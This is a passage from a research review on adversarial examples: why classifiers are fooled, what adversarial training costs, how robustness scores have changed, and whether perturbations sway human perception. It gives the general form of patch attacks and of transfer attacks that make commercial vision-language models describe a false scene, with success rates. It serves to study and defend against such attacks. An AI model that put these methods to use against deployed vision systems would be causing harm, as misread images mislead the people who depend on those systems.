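Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and the features' directions then overlap. For example, three features could be arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so adding one unit of the second feature lowers the reading of the first by half a unit. An attacker could weaken the "dog" feature by slightly strengthening many features unrelated to dogs, which would also explain why perturbations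 usually look like noise.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that interference between features in superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. It also suggests that attacks carry over between models because correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data end up with similar interference.

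The superposition and fragile-feature accounts may fit together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses artificial data in which the robust features were chosen in advance. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer features to pack into the same space. Nobody has a list of the features in real photographs to check this against.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

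The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and teaches the network the correct labels for the attacked versions. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in a paper published in 2018. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the worst loss an attacker could cause, averaged over the training pictures:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

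The iterated attack finds an approximate answer to the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts θ.

Every step of the attack requires another pass through the network. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation with the usual ten-step attack. They trained their best network on 500 million examples, most of them synthetic.

A one-step attack takes much less computation, but training with it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained this way at a limit of 12/255 still labelled 80.23% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 0.00% of attacked ones. At 2/255, the same method worked, and the network labelled 74.72% of attacked pictures correctly. Modified one-step methods avoided the collapse at 12/255 and reached 30% to 32% on attacked pictures.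 The collapse also shows a limit of the linear explanation, because if the network responded linearly everywhere within the limit, one step would be the strongest attack, and a network that resisted it would also resist other attacks within the limit.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where the architectures matched exactly, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a much larger collection with 1,000 categories) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary models came from published results with different training recipes.

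Resisting small changes can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter, as with the handwritten 3 that becomes an 8.

### Robustness scores from 2018 to 2026

Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under it. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The first three rows come from a late 2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, and the last comes from Bunzel.

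| Model | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The best scores on the other standard tests were 44.78% for CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255. Both also came from Amini and colleagues, who modify networks after training. When Bunzel collected the data in 2026, the newest leaderboard entry was from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may just have turned to other problems.

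A standard test is necessary because many defences stop only the attacks that their inventors tried. On the 2020 leaderboard, one published defence had 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and another had 0.00%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful processors of the time. Their experiments used roughly 10²² operations in total, so the estimate is a large extrapolation, but it still makes it unlikely that scale alone will solve the problem.

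### Why a pixel limit only approximates what people miss

Researchers limit the change to each pixel because the limit is easy to calculate, but people do not compare pictures pixel by pixel. A change of eight steps in pixel value may be invisible in grass but show up as blotches in a clear sky. A change within the limit can also turn one object into another, because the limit does not depend on what the picture shows.

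Bartoldson and colleagues examined how often an attack within the limit changes what a picture shows. Their best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled these pictures. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people were about 25% less accurate than on the original versions.

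The researchers classified 727 pictures as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. In the rest, no clear object remained. If the people had labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, they would have scored 90.46% on the whole test, close to the 90% at which the fitted curves levelled off.

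The match is suggestive but weak evidence that 90% is a real ceiling. Only three people took part, all of them researchers on the project, and they might have made errors on some of the 7,371 pictures they did not label. The pictures were also optimised to fool the network, so the human score doesn't show how well people would do on pictures optimised to fool people. There is stronger evidence that the standard test exaggerates how far networks fall short. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimated human score to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points.

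A network can also resist small changes without sorting pictures the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each classifier matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8%.

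The figure of about 50% follows from the design, because when two classifiers always disagree and there are only two options, exactly one of them matches the person. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers was regularly the one that matched. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

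### Patches and altered objects

An attacker can make a visible change to an image, and it may be enough that people think nothing of it. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a colourful sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster when placed beside the fruit. Such an attack limits the area of the change but not how much each pixel can change. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 image lets the attacker set about 2,500 pixels to any colour.

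A printed patch also has to work from different distances and angles, and in different light. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated views at once:

maximise over patch p: average over views t of log P(target | picture with p under view t)

Anish Athalye and colleagues used a similar method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and it only labelled signs, so the result does not show that a commercial car would fail to stop.

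A driver would see the stickers on the stop sign and dismiss them as vandalism. People and models can both detect a patch but differ in whether they treat it as relevant, whereas only models can detect an invisible perturbation. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gives no guarantee against patches, which change a few pixels by up to 255 steps. A suspicious person can find and remove a patch, but can hardly do the same with a perturbation spread over the whole picture.

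### Perturbations against commercial models

The companies behind the best-known VLMs do not release the models' parameters, so outsiders cannot calculate the gradient and have to rely on perturbations that transfer from open models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that simple transfer attacks are less effective against commercial models. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore combined several substitute models and varied the input during optimisation.

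In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make commercial models describe a different scene from the one in the picture. For 100 pairs of pictures, they optimised perturbations of at most 16/255 on open image encoders, without querying the commercial models. The attack succeeded on 93% of pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two earlier methods did about as well on GPT-5 and Gemini, but succeeded on only 9% and 20% of pairs with Claude.

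These rates depend on a generous definition of success. An AI judge compared the model's description of the altered picture with its description of the target scene, and a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a success. The table shows the results under stricter conditions for a variant of the attack that also sent the commercial model 121 queries for each picture.

| Limit per value | Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
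|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Human ratings give the lenient threshold some support. Three annotators who did not know the judge's verdicts found that 77.7% of the descriptions from the query-free attack matched the target, compared with 79.3% by the automatic score. But only 10% to 19% of those descriptions mentioned all three keywords for the target scene, so the models usually got the gist of the false scene but missed its details.

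The size of the perturbation matters too. A limit of 16/255 is four times the usual limit for ImageNet classifiers. The measured distortion corresponds to a typical change of about eight steps per value, which a careful viewer might notice in a smooth part of the picture. At the usual 4/255, the attack rarely worked on Gemini and almost never on Claude. Current commercial models are therefore vulnerable to changes that a casual viewer would probably overlook, but the evidence that they are vulnerable to invisible changes is much weaker.

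Extra reasoning gave limited protection. Without queries, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking mode and 64% in normal mode, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Reasoning about a picture cannot help much if the encoder has already turned it into the wrong description.

### Whether foveated sampling helps

The eye's coarse peripheral sampling and frequent movements could, in theory, weaken an attack. Coarse sampling averages neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation that raises half of them by eight steps and lowers the other half by the same amount cancels out. Moving the gaze changes which pixels the system samples finely, so a perturbation designed for one fixation may fail at the next.

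Several studies have found a benefit. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) applied a network to different regions of a picture, which is closer to cropping than to the eye's uneven sampling. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) blurred the training pictures and faded their colour with distance from a chosen point. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) studied systems that take in a picture through a series of glimpses.

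But an attacker who knows about the sampling can adapt to it. If the attacker raises all the pixels in a neighbourhood by eight steps, instead of only half of them, the average also rises by eight steps and the perturbation survives the blur. If the gaze moves, the attacker can optimise over many possible fixations, as the designer of a patch does over many viewing angles. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have often failed against better ones, as the 2020 leaderboard shows, so a foveated model's score means little until the model has been tested against an attack designed for it.

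The type of coarse sampling may also matter. *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (2020) compared models that represented the periphery as texture, in line with the summary-statistics account of human vision, with models that only blurred it. The texture models were better at classifying new pictures and handling partly covered scenes, but the researchers left open how well the models resist adversarial attacks. In Bunzel's data, the most robust models on every test are conventional networks that have no fovea and were trained adversarially. Foveated sampling may make some attacks harder, but nobody has shown that it can replace adversarial training.

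## Whether adversarial images also affect people

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, but perturbations designed on one network often transfer to others. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether they also transfer to people. Summaries of this work often state that adversarial images fool people too, which could mean any of three things:

- People can guess which wrong label a network will give a picture.
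- Perturbations shift people's choices slightly in the same direction as a network's.
- Perturbations make people misperceive what a picture shows.

Whether adversarial images cause people to misperceive depends on what counts as an error. If the correct label were whatever people said, they could never be wrong. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore used the original photograph's label as the correct one, assuming that a small perturbation does not change what the photograph shows.

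### Altered photographs seen for a fraction of a second

In their experiment, 38 people classified photographs as cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up in their answers. The short exposure also gives the brain little time to use feedback between visual areas, which the networks in the study lack.

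Each perturbation was optimised to make ten networks choose the wrong one of the two categories. A layer in front of the networks blurred each photograph more towards its edges, so the attack could not rely on details the eye would miss. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice.

Any added noise might make a photograph harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations turned upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made more errors with the upright version, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval). On two networks that were not used to design the perturbations, the upright attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

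The perturbation may affect people partly by covering up useful details. When 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one (13.5% against 8.9%).

Another test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem by offering only wrong answers. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. Hiding parts of an aeroplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat, yet people chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly. The experiment is evidence that perturbations shift people's choices, but only for visible perturbations and very brief glimpses.

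### Guessing the label that a network will choose

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine". The study mostly used fooling images, which look meaningless to people but which a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 such images and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did so more often than chance would predict.

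In later experiments, people chose between the network's first and second choices, or from all 48 labels at once. Other participants tried to predict the network's errors on altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. Zhou and Firestone usually reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. This share ranged from 81% to 98% in the first five experiments.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to this measure in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* When people chose from 48 labels, anyone who matched the network on two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By that rule, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. Among the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, nobody matched the network on even half of the images. The table shows the average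 agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data.

| What people chose between | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, naming the image themselves | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% |
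| Nine possible misreadings of an altered digit | 16% | 11% |
| Two labels for a photograph with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% |
| Two labels for an altered 3D object | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every row, but Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were matching simple features such as colour. One fooling image contained a glowing orange curve, and the network classified the image as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. A person choosing between a volcano and a random object can pick the volcano by elimination.

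The researchers therefore showed 100 people ten of the images, each with four labels that fitted its visible features. For the orange curve, the alternatives to the network's label were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% for another 100 people who were given random alternatives.

Agreement also depended on the choice of image. Dujmović and colleagues took several images that a network had labelled with equal confidence and asked people which looked most and least like the named object. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images but below chance on the least convincing. Agreement was at chance for noise-like images that the researchers generated themselves.

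Dujmović and colleagues found 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Images that fool many networks might exploit something general about vision, so people might agree with the networks more often on them. But when people chose among four labels that all fitted the visible features, they picked the networks' label less often than chance.

These controls make disagreement between people and the network more likely, because the researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement and people had already rated some of the images as poor examples. Random labels make agreement more likely, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People can often rule out labels unrelated to an image, but they seldom pick the network's label from plausible alternatives. People who guess that a network will label a yellow blob a bagel also do not mistake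 the blob for a bagel themselves.

### Choosing between two altered versions of a picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations and gave people as long as they liked. They showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a named category. For example, people might see two pictures of the same vase of flowers, one perturbed so that networks classify it as a cat and the other so that they classify it as a truck, and be asked which looked more like a cat. Neither picture shows a cat, so people can't answer from the visible content, which makes any influence of the perturbation easier to detect.

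The maximum change was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. About 100 people took part for each category or pair of categories, and each made 104 choices, eight of which had an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention. The table gives 95% intervals for how often they chose the version the networks favoured, averaged over all four sizes of change.

| The two versions | People | Chose the predicted version |
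|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object made more truck-like | 389 | 55% to 57% |

The cat stands for whichever category the question named. Each comparison has a weakness that another addresses. A perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, but sharpening would not explain why mirroring the perturbation weakens its effect. The mirrored version looked less distorted, so people might have based their choice on distortion, but a further control showed no sign of this. In the third comparison, people were asked two questions about the same pair, "which is more like a cat?" and "which is more like a truck?". Their answers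 changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the cleaner or more striking picture.

The effect grew with the size of the perturbation. In the third comparison, people chose the predicted version on 52% of trials when no pixel value changed by more than two steps. The average over the four sizes was about 56%, so the three larger sizes must have averaged about 57%. The effect did not seem to come from a few unusual pictures, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data.

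For networks, the same perturbations had a much larger effect. With a limit of two steps, a network that had played no part in designing the perturbations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time. In signal detection terms, sensitivity in a choice between two options is d′ = √2 × z(p), where p is the share of predicted choices:

people: d′ = 1.414 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07

network: d′ = 1.414 × z(0.853) ≈ 1.48

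The network was therefore about 21 times as sensitive to the perturbation. A result of 52% would also occur if the perturbation decided one choice in 25 and people guessed at random on the rest.

Participants were not aware of this influence. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two of the researchers, reports that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The study gives strong evidence that perturbations slightly shift people's choices, but it does not show that they misperceive the images.

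The researchers attribute the shared bias to statistical patterns in natural images, to which both people and networks are sensitive. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real information about categories. Similarity between networks and the anatomy of the visual system seems a less likely cause. Self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture, resemble the visual system less than convolutional networks, which process small neighbouring regions first. Yet perturbations from self-attention networks influenced people at least as much. When people compared the two kinds directly, they chose the self-attention version as more like the named category about 61% of the time. The self-attention perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely.

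### Larger changes designed on robust networks

Fooling an adversarially trained network takes larger changes to an image than fooling a standard one, and these changes often look like parts of real objects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used such networks to design images that change what people report seeing (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023).

They measured a perturbation by its total size across the picture:

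size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

This limits the overall change but allows large changes in a few places. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random noise of up to about 30 has little effect on people's ability to recognise objects. Gaziv and colleagues therefore set 30 as their upper limit. A picture has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of size 30 changes each by a root-mean-square average of 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale. This is much less than the difference between two photographs, but more than most perturbations in research on adversarial examples.

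In the study, 119 people recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers. With perturbations of size 30 from a robust network, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong for people as for a similar robust network to cause the same disruption.

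Gaziv and colleagues also tried to steer people towards a particular animal. With image changes of size 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a photograph of the intended animal, with the same limit on total change, had no effect, so the limit was too tight to steer people by simply pasting in a new animal. The method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet (55%).

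### Misperception or a changed picture

These are by far the largest effects on people, but it is unclear whether people misperceived the pictures. If a dog perturbed towards "frog" has acquired the eyes and skin of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable description. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds, which suggests that a slightly longer look would not have corrected their answers. Elsayed and colleagues asked people to judge, without a time limit, whether a picture still showed the original object. Gaziv and colleagues did not run such a test at size 30, so the correct label for their altered pictures is uncertain.

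*L-WISE* (2024), a study of how people learn to recognise categories, uses perturbations from a robust network to make the correct category easier to see. In one example, the perturbation added something like an entire second antelope to the foreground, so a person could reasonably report seeing two antelopes.

Forcing people to pick a category can also make the effect look stronger than it is. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the researchers acknowledge that the pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. With nine buttons and no way to decline, someone who sees a greenish smudge may press "frog" without seeing a frog. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a design that adds a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

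Even changes within the usual limits sometimes alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations of at most eight steps, designed against a robust model, "not infrequently" affected people in a similar way. This was an informal observation from a collection of small pictures, not a controlled experiment. In such cases, the person and the network may both be right about what the altered picture shows, as with the attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

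Gaziv and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that robust networks have become good models of human vision. That is reasonable for predicting which changes affect people, but Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks can still sort pictures differently from people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also cites evidence that the networks' patterns of errors differ from people's.

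Later work has studied differences between individuals, as well as the brain. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to generate ambiguous digits and collected answers from 400 people, 246 of whom passed its attention checks. The resulting 116,715 answers record how people differ on the same digits. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested tiny perturbations on models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, but notes that the perturbations' effect on the brain itself is unknown.

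### Whether someone could exploit the effect

The perturbations that mislead commercial models have little effect on people, who often don't notice them. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 people who compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side did no better than chance at finding the altered one when the limit was four steps. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people told to look for alterations in single pictures flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at eight steps and 42% at 16.

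In one example from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that commercial models did not recognise an original and its altered copy as the same picture, even side by side. By contrast, the two versions looked almost identical to the people in Veerabadran's study.

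Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak bias could still matter across a large population, because software can alter pictures automatically. Someone might try to make a politician's photograph look slightly more trustworthy. But the experiments tested only physical categories, such as cats and trucks, and nobody has shown that a perturbation can change an impression of character. The 52% result also comes from a choice in which the visible object didn't help people decide. Outside the laboratory, the object usually does help, and most people would go by what they can see.

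Perturbations from robust networks change people's answers much more reliably. But at the size Gaziv and colleagues used, the typical change is larger than the 16-step limit at which people flagged 42% of altered pictures. An attacker who can alter a picture that much could often get the same result by replacing it with a different one.
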